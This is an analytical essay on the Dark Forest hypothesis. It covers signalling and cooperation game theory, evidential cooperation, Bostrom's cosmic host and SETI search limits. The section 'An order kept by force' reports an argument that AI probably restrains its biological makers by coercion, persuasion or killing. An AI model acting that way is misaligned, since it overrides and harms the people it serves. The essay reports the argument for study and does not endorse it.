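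Revealing its position does not prove that a civilization is peaceful. Vidal and colleagues point out that doing so exposes the sender to attack. But a hostile civilization runs the same risk, or a smaller one if it is strong. Kent also doubts that humanity's openness would convince anyone, because aliens who looked closely at Earth would find our intentions "at best, mixed and fickle". If we found a weaker species on a nearby planet rich in resources, he expects that our leaders would profess noble aims and that we would probably colonize the planet in the long run. An aggressor also may not care whether its victim is peaceful.

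Ou suggests irreversible disarmament, gifts of resources and disclosure of technology. A would-be conqueror gives up more by disarming than a peaceful civilization does, but a distant observer can't check for hidden weapons. Disarmament would also require giving up starships, which can be used as weapons. Both kinds of civilization lose about the same by giving away resources.

Disclosing technology looks more promising to me, if the sender shares plans for defending against its own weapons. The plans would travel at the speed of light, the receiver could test them, and sharing them would mainly hurt a sender that intended to attack. Even if the receiver drew no conclusion about the sender's motives, the defenses could make strikes less reliable, which might be enough to make restraint risk-dominant. The receiver would still have to worry that the plans contained a trap or that the sender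 had other weapons.

Even a reliable signal has drawbacks. If every peaceful civilization is expected to send it, one that stays silent because it is poor or unaware of the custom will look like an enemy. A signal also shows only what the sender intended when it sent it, and a neighbour 200 light-years away could have changed its mind in the two centuries before the signal arrived.

### Starting with small stakes

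Offensive realists, who believe that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that states can usefully signal peaceful intentions. They argue that peaceful states won't cooperate if it is dangerous, and that hostile states will cooperate too if it is safe. The political scientist Andrew Kydd replied that there is always a level of risk that peaceful states will accept and hostile states won't. Both kinds of state lose equally when someone exploits their cooperation, but only hostile states prefer exploiting a partner to cooperating with it, so peaceful states are always more willing to cooperate.

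*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains Kydd's model and tests it in a laboratory. Two players meet twice, and each time both choose whether to cooperate. A peaceful player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner. For a hostile player, these payoffs are reversed. Either kind of player loses 1 if its partner exploits it and gets 0 if neither cooperates. The stakes in the first meeting can be larger or smaller than in the second.

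Let h be the chance that the other player is peaceful, and let r be the first-round stakes divided by the second-round stakes. These payoffs imply that when h is below one half and r is between 2h and 2h/(1 − 2h), a peaceful player will cooperate in the first meeting and a hostile one will not.

| Chance that the other side is peaceful | Lowest first-round stakes that work | Highest first-round stakes that work |
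|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 150% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 1% | 2% | 2.04% |

Below this range, a hostile player cooperates at first to set up a more profitable betrayal, while above it a peaceful player is too frightened to cooperate. A suitable level always exists, but the range becomes very narrow when trust is low, so a small mistake about what the other side values would put the chosen level outside it.

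In the laboratory, intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted. But people cooperated much less often than his model implies, and even the best signals left them quite unsure about each other. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, contrary to Kydd's theory. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may still describe how people with ordinary biases behave. This is a problem for the claim that rationality makes civilizations ruthless, because in Kydd's model perfectly rational players escape mutual fear.

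Civilizations around different stars may have trouble finding anything small to risk. One with many settlements could reveal the position of a minor outpost and wait to see whether it survived, but one confined to a single planet can't reveal its position without risking everything.

### Repeated dealing across light-years

A civilization that could gain by attacking a peaceful partner may still hold back to protect the benefits of future cooperation. People in experiments learn to show the same restraint when another round is likely, but those rounds last only seconds.

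Let P be what each side gets per round when both strike, R what each gets when both show restraint, and T what a side gets by striking a restrained partner, with P < R < T. Suppose the partner answers any strike by striking in every later round. An attacker then gets T once and P from then on, instead of R every time. The value of those later rounds depends on the yearly discount rate, i, which measures how much less a payoff counts for each year of delay, and on the round-trip time for a message, τ. Ou's condition for restraint to be the better choice is

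iτ ≤ ln((T − P)/(T − R)).

If each side gets 1 when both strike, 3 when both hold back and 5 for striking a partner that holds back, an attacker gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Restraint is therefore at least as good as attacking when the next round counts at least half as much as the present one. This holds as long as the annual discount rate times the round-trip time in years is no more than ln 2, or about 0.69. For civilizations ten light-years apart, the round trip takes 20 years, so the discount rate can be up to about 3.5 percent a year. At a thousand light-years, the round trip takes 2,000 years and the limit falls to about 0.035 percent.

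Very old civilizations might be that patient. Lane uses their long horizons to explain why they would destroy a future rival, but the same patience would also lead them to value a partnership that pays off over millennia. The discount rate also has to include the chance that the partnership ends for some other reason. With a 2,000-year round trip, even a civilization that didn't mind waiting would need that chance to stay below about one in 2,900 per year.

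A more serious problem is that a strike that destroys its target leaves nobody to punish the attacker. Suppose strikes succeed seven times in ten, and living without the neighbour is worth 3 a round, the same as living in peace with it. The highest discount rate that supports restraint over a 20-year round trip then falls from 3.5 to about 1.3 percent. If living without the neighbour is worth 4, an attacker can expect 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 in each later round, compared with 3 from peace, so even a perfectly patient civilization will attack. Repeated dealing is therefore better suited to protecting a border or an exchange of knowledge than to preventing extermination, unless the target has enough settlements to survive and respond.

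Repeated dealings can also make signals less informative. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models a state that is unsure of another's intentions. It finds that stricter rewards for good behaviour and punishments for bad give a hostile state more reason to behave well, so its good behaviour reveals less about its intentions. Even after a thousand years of peace, a civilization might know only that its neighbour has never had a weapon good enough to escape punishment.

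### Choosing as a similar mind would choose

Two civilizations might cooperate without exchanging anything. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose a player faces an exact copy of itself in an identical room. The player can't affect the copy's choice, but both will make the same choice, so they will either both cooperate or both defect.

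Philosophers disagree about what the player should do. On the standard reading of causal decision theory, the player should consider only what an action causes, and so should defect. Under evidential decision theory, the player should also consider what the action is evidence for, and so should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality".

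Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts one of Hofstadter's examples, in which 20 people who think alike receive the same letter. Each can either take $5 or give $2 to every other participant. Each gets $5 if they all take the money and $38 if they all give. On the evidential view, giving makes sense even if they aren't exact copies, as long as one person's decision to give makes each of the other 19 about 13 percentage points more likely to give. The expected gain is then 19 × $2 × 0.13, which is roughly the $5 that person gives up.

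This reasoning draws the opposite conclusion from one of Liu's own premises. Luo Ji says that civilizations are all identical, and concludes that each will shoot because the others will. But if they reason identically, each can expect the others to hold back if it does, a result they all prefer. With weapons that work seven times in ten and a base threat of one in ten, perfect correlation between non-hostile civilizations would make waiting a third as dangerous as striking. Weaker correlation could also favour waiting. A civilization that initially gave a non-hostile neighbour a 50 percent chance of holding back would do better to wait if its own restraint raised that chance to about 78 percent.

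Correlated decisions don't help against the tenth of civilizations that are hostile. Oesterheld explains that acting for a particular reason gives no evidence about agents who don't share that reason, so cooperating on these grounds with people who laugh at superrationality would be pointless. When weapons almost never fail, the hostile tenth is still reason enough to strike, however closely the other civilizations' decisions match.

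It is also unclear how alike two alien minds would be. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, expect some convergence, either because there is one correct way to reason or because successful agents tend to reason in similarly effective ways. They acknowledge that this is contested. Octopuses and humans both solve problems well, but their minds evolved for different surroundings, and species from different planets would not share even a distant ancestor. Two civilizations could both build telescopes and still use different decision theories. If the first used causal decision theory and the second used evidential decision theory, the second would be wrong to treat its own restraint as strong evidence that the first would also hold back.

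### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld's main proposal involves civilizations too far apart ever to meet. If the universe is vast or infinite, it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things. Researchers call cooperation with them evidential cooperation in large worlds. For example, a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering might have already eliminated nearly all of it nearby. With a small sacrifice, it could do a great deal for values such as art or knowledge. Elsewhere, a civilization devoted to art may be able to relieve a great deal of suffering with a similarly small sacrifice. If each helps the other's cause because it expects similar minds to do the same, both get more of what they want.

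Weak correlations can be enough because there are so many agents. If your decision to cooperate raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, about ten million more of them will. But your decision also makes agents who share your values more likely to cooperate, when they could have spent their resources directly on those values. In Nguyen and Aldred's illustration, there are a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each can spend $1 on its own values or have $3 spread across everyone's. Your choice raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. Keeping the dollar is then worth about $21 to your values, and sharing is worth about $30. With these numbers, sharing is worthwhile only if your influence over agents with different values is at least about a third of your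 influence over those who share yours, and nobody knows the real ratio.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, finds further difficulties. If agents believe that everyone else already shares their values, they have nothing to trade. In one of his examples, the gains from cooperation are roughly proportional to the square of the probability they assign to others having different values, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. The agents also have to settle on the same compromise without talking, and a smaller group may do better by making its own arrangement. Two agents who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of this research took place, does not currently prioritize it, according to its *Overview*.

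This kind of cooperation gives a civilization a reason to spare its neighbour if distant agents would want the neighbour to live. But the reward is good things happening in places the civilization will never see. In a LessWrong discussion of their essay, posted there as *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, the writers agree that the idea matters much less in practice to anyone who doesn't care about such places. A civilization that follows Liu's first axiom, and puts its own survival above everything, therefore has little reason to cooperate in this way. It could still consider how its decisions correlate with its neighbour's, because that affects whether it survives.

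### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that cooperation of this kind might support rules for the whole cosmos. He defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose "preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". Its members might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it.

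Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because one could arise in several independent ways. If we are in a simulation, there is at least one simulator. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, and some physical theories imply a multiverse with still more. Humanity might also create a member of the host by building a superintelligence. None of these possibilities requires other civilizations in the observable universe, whose existence Bostrom considers far from certain and arguably not even likely.

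The host's members might agree on norms because advanced societies come to want similar things, because they are in contact, or because each predicts the others' choices and adjusts its own. Bostrom argues that following such norms could be prudent for us, since how others treat us may depend on whether we do. We could also have moral reasons to follow them. A traveller sharing a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open should perhaps leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. And if there are moral truths, the host has probably understood them better than we have.

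Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates widely and respects these norms. He tentatively suggests that the host would want us to build one, and would object to delays that made it much more likely that we never did. It might accept a delay that helped us work out how to control the system's goals, provided the system was also considerate of others.

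A norm against unprovoked extermination would give a civilization a reason for restraint regardless of its neighbour's intentions. But Bostrom doesn't establish that such a norm exists. One critic breaks Bostrom's argument into five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it: advanced minds are rational in a recognizable sense, some of them can coordinate over vast distances, they have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole, those preferences give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence could discover what they are. If each claim were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, there would be about a one in three chance that all five were true.

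Coordination seems the weakest step. Members that can't meet have to predict one another, which again raises the problem of how alike their minds are. A superintelligence on Earth might work out that a host probably exists but be unable to tell what it wants. The host might even want different things from different civilizations.

The critic also distinguishes a norm from domination. A norm lasts because many parties expect one another to follow it and are prepared to respond if someone doesn't. Under domination, a rule holds only because one party can easily impose it on the rest. Either could give us a prudent reason to obey, but a ruler's strength doesn't by itself give us a moral reason.

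### An order kept by force

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues that the absence of visible alien civilizations suggests rule by force. Either humanity is the first civilization, or something regularly stops civilizations from spreading visibly through space. Large-scale expansion would require enormous computing power, and a civilization with that much would build human-level AI before it expanded very far. Biological beings are unlikely to restrain themselves for long, so the essay concludes that AI probably restrains them. The AI could persuade them or kill them, but the essay considers coercion the most likely method because it would suit any AI that regarded unlimited expansion as dangerous or immoral.

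A commenter objects that we don't see any AI civilizations either. The reply is that a single dominant AI could keep to a preference for staying small much more consistently than a biological population could. That explains how an AI might limit its own civilization, but not why AIs built on separate planets would all want to. If they stay small because older civilizations destroy those that grow, fear is still the reason we don't see them, as in the Dark Forest hypothesis.

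A power that ruled many civilizations could punish aggressors, which nobody does in the Dark Forest. *Dark Forest Theory* calculates how strong such a power would need to be. If q is the chance that a strike succeeds, waiting is safer than striking, whatever the neighbour does, when the power adds at least q² to an attacker's chance of destruction. For strikes that succeed seven times in ten, that is 49 percentage points. A much weaker power could still make peace possible, just as a small risk from witnesses can. Hobbes likewise argued that people escape mutual fear by accepting a sovereign. A sovereign on a distant star would respond too slowly, so it would need machines stationed near the civilizations it governed.

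Life under such a power could still resemble the Dark Forest, depending on what the power punishes. If it attacks only aggressors, a civilization can make itself safe by leaving its neighbours alone, and Liu is wrong that every rational civilization must strike. If it destroys any civilization that grows or makes itself known, the others must hide as they do in the novel, although they have less reason to attack one another. Kent imagines a galaxy like this, with one dominant predator that stays as stealthy as possible and many quiet species that it hasn't found. He thinks that advertising our existence there would most likely be suicidal. If the power stayed hidden, we might be unable to tell from Earth whether it was a predator or attacked only aggressors.

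## Does the silence of the sky favour either position?

Astronomers have searched for other civilizations since the 1960s without a confirmed detection. Liu's hypothesis explains that result, but the result does little to support it over other explanations. From Earth, a Galaxy whose civilizations hide and attack one another would look much the same as one whose civilizations are quiet and peaceful, or one with hardly any civilizations.

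### What astronomers have looked for

Most searches have been for narrowband radio signals, which span a range of frequencies too narrow for any known natural source. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, describes a search with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia that covered more than 70,000 stars. It detected about 100 million candidate signals, all of which came from human technology. Margot concludes with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter the search could detect. To be detectable from 20,000 light-years away, a transmitter would have to beam at Earth continuously with more than 2,000 times the effective power of the Arecibo radar.

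When a search of n stars finds nothing, the share of stars with a detectable transmitter is probably below about 3/n. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) estimates that about 301,000 extra stars within some 8,000 light-years happen to lie in a telescope's view during radio surveys. Including them lowers the limit to around one in 100,000 for transmitters of similar power. If that share held throughout a Galaxy of 100 billion stars, there could still be a million such transmitters.

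Weaker transmitters are harder to rule out. Margot's search could detect a transmitter like Arecibo's only within 415 light-years. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) gives an expected range of 32 to 79 light-years for its survey of the direction opposite the Sun, from which observers could see Earth cross the Sun's face. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) reports a search for steady transmitters across a wider band and concludes that fewer than about one star in 43,000 has a transmitter of the strongest kind.

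Other astronomers have looked for waste heat. Vidal and colleagues report that a search of 5 million sources found seven small red stars with more infrared light than expected. Partly built energy collectors could cause the excess, but so could dust. Searches for entire galaxies altered by technology have produced no promising candidates. The "Wow!" radio signal of 1977 lasted 72 seconds, and nobody has detected it again.

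Tighter limits on the number of civilizations depend on assumptions about what those civilizations want. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) estimates that the Galaxy has at most about 100,000 civilizations interested in interstellar communication, because none nearby seems to be signalling to us. The limit drops to about 10,000 because none has sent a spaceship. Neither limit applies to civilizations that are hiding.

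### Why finding nothing cannot separate the two positions

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. It multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The numbers below are invented.

| Hypothesis | Initial probability | Chance of finding nothing so far | Revised probability |
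|---|---|---|---|
| Many civilizations that hide and strike | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| Many civilizations that hide but show restraint | 20% | 90% | 25% |
| Many conspicuous civilizations | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Few or no other civilizations | 40% | 100% | 55% |

The silence of the sky makes the Dark Forest slightly more likely, but it also supports the hypothesis that civilizations are peaceful and hide. The second hypothesis starts out twice as likely as the first and stays twice as likely, because both predict the silence equally well. The silence counts against restraint only if peaceful civilizations would be common and easy to see. They might not be easy to see, since they too have reason to hide from a hostile minority.

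The revised figures also depend on the initial ones, which nobody knows. In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) used Bayesian reasoning to examine whether the lack of visible civilizations supports a common argument about humanity's prospects. They found that the answer depended critically on the probabilities they started with.

An almost empty Galaxy gains the most in the table, and it is a serious possibility. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that, if we account properly for scientific uncertainty, we may well be alone in the Galaxy, or even in the observable universe. A high average estimate can hide this. Suppose there is an even chance that life arises easily, giving the Galaxy 10,000 civilizations, and an even chance that it arises so rarely that we are alone. The average is about 5,000, even though there is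 a 50% chance that there are no other civilizations whose silence needs explaining.

### Does everyone have to hide?

The hypotheses in the table may not predict a quiet sky as well as the table assumes. If there are 1,000 other civilizations and each is 99 percent likely to stay quiet, the chance that all of them do is only about one in 23,000. For at least an even chance of silence, each civilization's chance of breaking it would have to be no more than about one in 1,400. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* raises this difficulty for any explanation based on what civilizations do. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites astronomers who use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that all civilizations behave alike.

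Searches have been so limited that we could easily have missed a lone broadcaster. The absence of a civilization that spreads from star to star is harder to explain, because such a civilization would eventually reach us.

Liu's hypothesis, unlike peaceful hiding, can explain the silence without every civilization choosing it, because those that don't are destroyed. Smith objects that a Galaxy of civilizations hiding their capabilities has nobody left to do the exterminating, but a hidden civilization might keep a weapon that it rarely uses. Kent gives it a motive, which is that noisy neighbours may attract predators. A species that prefers to avoid all contact might therefore decide that killing its neighbours was safer than leaving them alone.

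But the killers also have to be close by. Suppose one is 1,000 light-years from a civilization that begins expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. Light from the expansion takes 1,000 years to reach the killer, and its weapon takes at least another 1,000 to arrive. By then the expanding civilization could have spread 200 light-years in every direction, through a region with more than 100,000 stars. If the killer were only 100 light-years away, the region would contain little more than 100 stars.

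In the disc-shaped Galaxy of the earlier example, it would take about 5.6 million randomly placed killers to give a new civilization a 95 percent chance of having one within 100 light-years.

A single old civilization could keep the sky silent with far fewer resources by stationing automated weapons around the stars. That is closer to the Berserker hypothesis than to Liu's, and it might not work. Kipping cites Forgan's finding that probes designed to hunt other self-replicating probes generally do not meaningfully reduce their numbers.

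Even imperfect enforcement could matter in the Bayesian comparison. Suppose the Dark Forest starts out half as likely as peaceful hiding, and the chance of finding nothing is 30 percent with killers and 10 percent without them. Finding nothing would then make the Dark Forest one and a half times as likely as peaceful hiding, but both would become less likely relative to an almost empty Galaxy. A power that punished expansion without fearing anyone could also keep the sky quiet, so enforcement isn't specific to the Dark Forest.

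### Loud and quiet civilizations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides civilizations into loud and quiet. Loud civilizations expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control. A civilization that doesn't do all three is quiet.

Hanson and colleagues start from the timing of human evolution. If intelligent life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared on a planet by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, so most civilizations should appear far in the future, and humanity looks surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues suggest that loud civilizations set a deadline, because once they have filled the universe, no more civilizations like ours can arise in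 empty space.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. On this account, we don't see them because they expand so quickly that they arrive soon after their light does. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from a civilization a billion light-years away would reach us about 110 million years before a frontier moving at 90 percent of light speed. If the frontier moved at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years' warning. When frontiers move at close to light speed, a loud civilization already controls most of the places from which it could be seen.

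The model makes a Galaxy crowded with hidden civilizations unlikely. Hanson and colleagues suppose that loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, which last a million years on average. The chance of a quiet civilization becoming loud must be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in our Galaxy, and below about one in ten million for us to expect that one is active now. If civilizations hid for a billion years, more of them would be active at the same time, which would loosen the second limit but not the first.

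A dark forest might keep the chance that low by killing civilizations before they became loud. But if it killed all of them, there would be no deadline, and humanity's early arrival would need another explanation. Other researchers also dispute the puzzle itself, challenging the idea that intelligence requires a series of very unlikely steps.

### Kipping's cosmological argument

Kipping avoids that dispute with a simpler model, which extends an argument that Michael Hart made in 1975 and Frank Tipler developed in 1980. Self-replicating probes could have crossed the Galaxy many times by now, so our existence suggests that nobody in the Galaxy ever launched aggressive ones. Kipping asks what happens if such probes can also travel between galaxies.

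In his model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance per year of launching a wave that spreads outwards and prevents new observers like us from arising wherever it goes. If X is the expected number of waves that would have reached a typical galaxy by today, the share of the universe they have filled is

1 − e⁻ˣ.

A tenfold increase in the launch rate, which raises X from about 0.69 to about 6.9, takes the universe from half full to 99.9 percent full.

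| Speed of the waves | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Nearly light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

If civilizations can spread between galaxies, an empty sky requires much stricter conformity among them. Suppose the average galaxy has produced 1,000 civilizations. For half the universe to remain empty, only about one civilization in a billion can have started a slow wave of expansion, or one in a trillion if the waves travel at nearly the speed of light. Civilizations that destroy others within our own Galaxy wouldn't be enough to explain the silence, because waves could arrive from other galaxies. Assuming that civilizations are peaceful doesn't remove the difficulty,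 since a civilization may refuse to attack anyone and still want to spread. If civilizations are extremely rare, the silence depends much less on how they behave.

### Expansion that nobody notices

Kipping's waves stop new observers from arising, but a civilization could spread without stopping them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand and leave only faint traces. On this view, the searches suggest that civilizations using the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but they don't rule out these quieter machines, which could even have reached the Solar System and left Earth alone.

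The near-light-speed travellers in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* might also be hard to notice. If 10,000 years passed in the Galaxy for each year on board, and they sent an expedition to Earth every year by their own clocks, one would arrive every 10,000 years.

Their ships would be fragile. If one hit a stationary 2-kilogram object, the impact would release as much energy as about 430 billion tonnes of TNT, some 65 times the estimated yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. A ship limited to the acceleration of Earth's gravity could shift its path sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year of Galactic time, so an enemy that knew its course could scatter debris in front of it.

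Enemies can also arise quickly by the travellers' clocks, which gives the travellers reasons both to hide and to strike first. Those reasons fit Liu's hypothesis, but they apply only if civilizations choose to live this way. The travellers could also protect themselves without killing anyone, by following an unpredictable course that would make them hard to hit. The paper therefore shows how a civilization might be both widespread and hidden, but it is much weaker evidence that such a civilization would attack.

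### What Earth's survival shows

Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for billions of years, so a civilization that noticed them would have had time to get here. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilization travelling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. Smith argues that if the most advanced civilizations were killing everyone they could see, they would already have killed us.

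This counts most against killers that attack any living planet, as Luo Ji's hunter would. It is much weaker evidence against killers that wait for radio signals, because ours have not travelled far.

The inference is also weak because only survivors can ask the question. In a safe galaxy, all of 100 living planets might produce civilizations, while in a dangerous one, killers might leave only one of the 100. Observers in either galaxy would find that their own planet had survived.

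Philosophers disagree about how to reason here. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Since all of them are survivors, our survival doesn't help us tell which Galaxy we are in. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which here favours the safe Galaxy because it has 100 times as many civilizations.

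Kipping notes that in a universe where civilizations arise often, they would also launch more waves of destructive expansion. If both rates rise together, the number of observers like us is greatest when waves have filled about 63 percent of space. Favouring universes with more observers can therefore suggest that destructive expansion happens elsewhere, even though the same assumption makes our survival reassuring.

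The time Earth took to produce a civilization is some evidence against the Dark Forest, and it is harder to dismiss. If attackers destroyed living planets at random, after an average of 500 million years, only about one planet in 3,000 would last four billion years. Most civilizations would then arise on planets where evolution happened to be fast. Earth took about four billion years, which would be surprising if such attackers existed and evolution often worked much faster, but nobody knows whether evolution does.

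Other planets could provide better evidence, because we would be here to study them whether or not life on them had survived. If astronomers found many old planets with life near the Sun, we could no longer explain Earth's survival as rare luck that only survivors could observe. The possible signs of life on K2-18b are still far too uncertain to provide much evidence.

### What would tell the positions apart

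Since both positions are compatible with finding nothing, the most useful evidence would show how civilizations treat one another.

| Observation | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A destroyed planet with no natural explanation | Someone strikes | One killer could be responsible |
| Two conspicuous civilizations living close together | Finding a neighbour need not lead to a strike | One could be a colony of the other |
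| Signals passing between two civilizations | They found each other and chose to talk | Both senders could belong to the same civilization |
| Many old living planets nearby | Killers do not attack every living planet they can reach | They might wait for technology |
| An ancient alien probe in the Solar System | Someone could have found Earth and left it alone | The probe might have failed, or still be watching |

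Evidence of one strike would show that the danger is real, but not that every rational civilization is dangerous. Liu's hypothesis would become much more plausible if conspicuous civilizations kept going quiet soon after they appeared, whatever their biology or history. Astronomers might need several cases in one region to rule out self-destruction.

The lack of known strikes is only weak evidence that none has happened. Dam notes that an attack can leave detectable effects that nobody has detected. Some effects would also be hard to recognize. The paper on near-light-speed travel suggests that fighting close to a giant black hole might produce signals that fall in frequency, but the fast radio bursts astronomers already observe often do the same.

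Civilizations coexisting openly would be the clearest evidence against Liu's universal claim. Suppose astronomers found two unrelated civilizations 50 light-years apart that had both been conspicuous for 10,000 years. Each would have had time to see the other and hit it with a nearly light-speed weapon about 100 times over. Something must have made restraint the better choice for them, even if we couldn't tell whether it was strong defences, fear of witnesses or concern for each other.

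An exchange of signals would be harder to identify. Vidal and colleagues explain that we might detect two civilizations talking without being able to decode their messages, but that secret or highly compressed messages look like noise. A reply to one of humanity's own messages would be easier to recognize, and would show that someone had found us and chosen to answer, although a hostile civilization might do so to gain time or information.

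Evidence could also turn up on Earth or the Moon. On Earth, erosion and the movement of the crust would probably have erased any artefacts more than about four million years old, but the Moon preserves its surface far better. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites a proposal to search existing spacecraft images of the Moon for alien technology.
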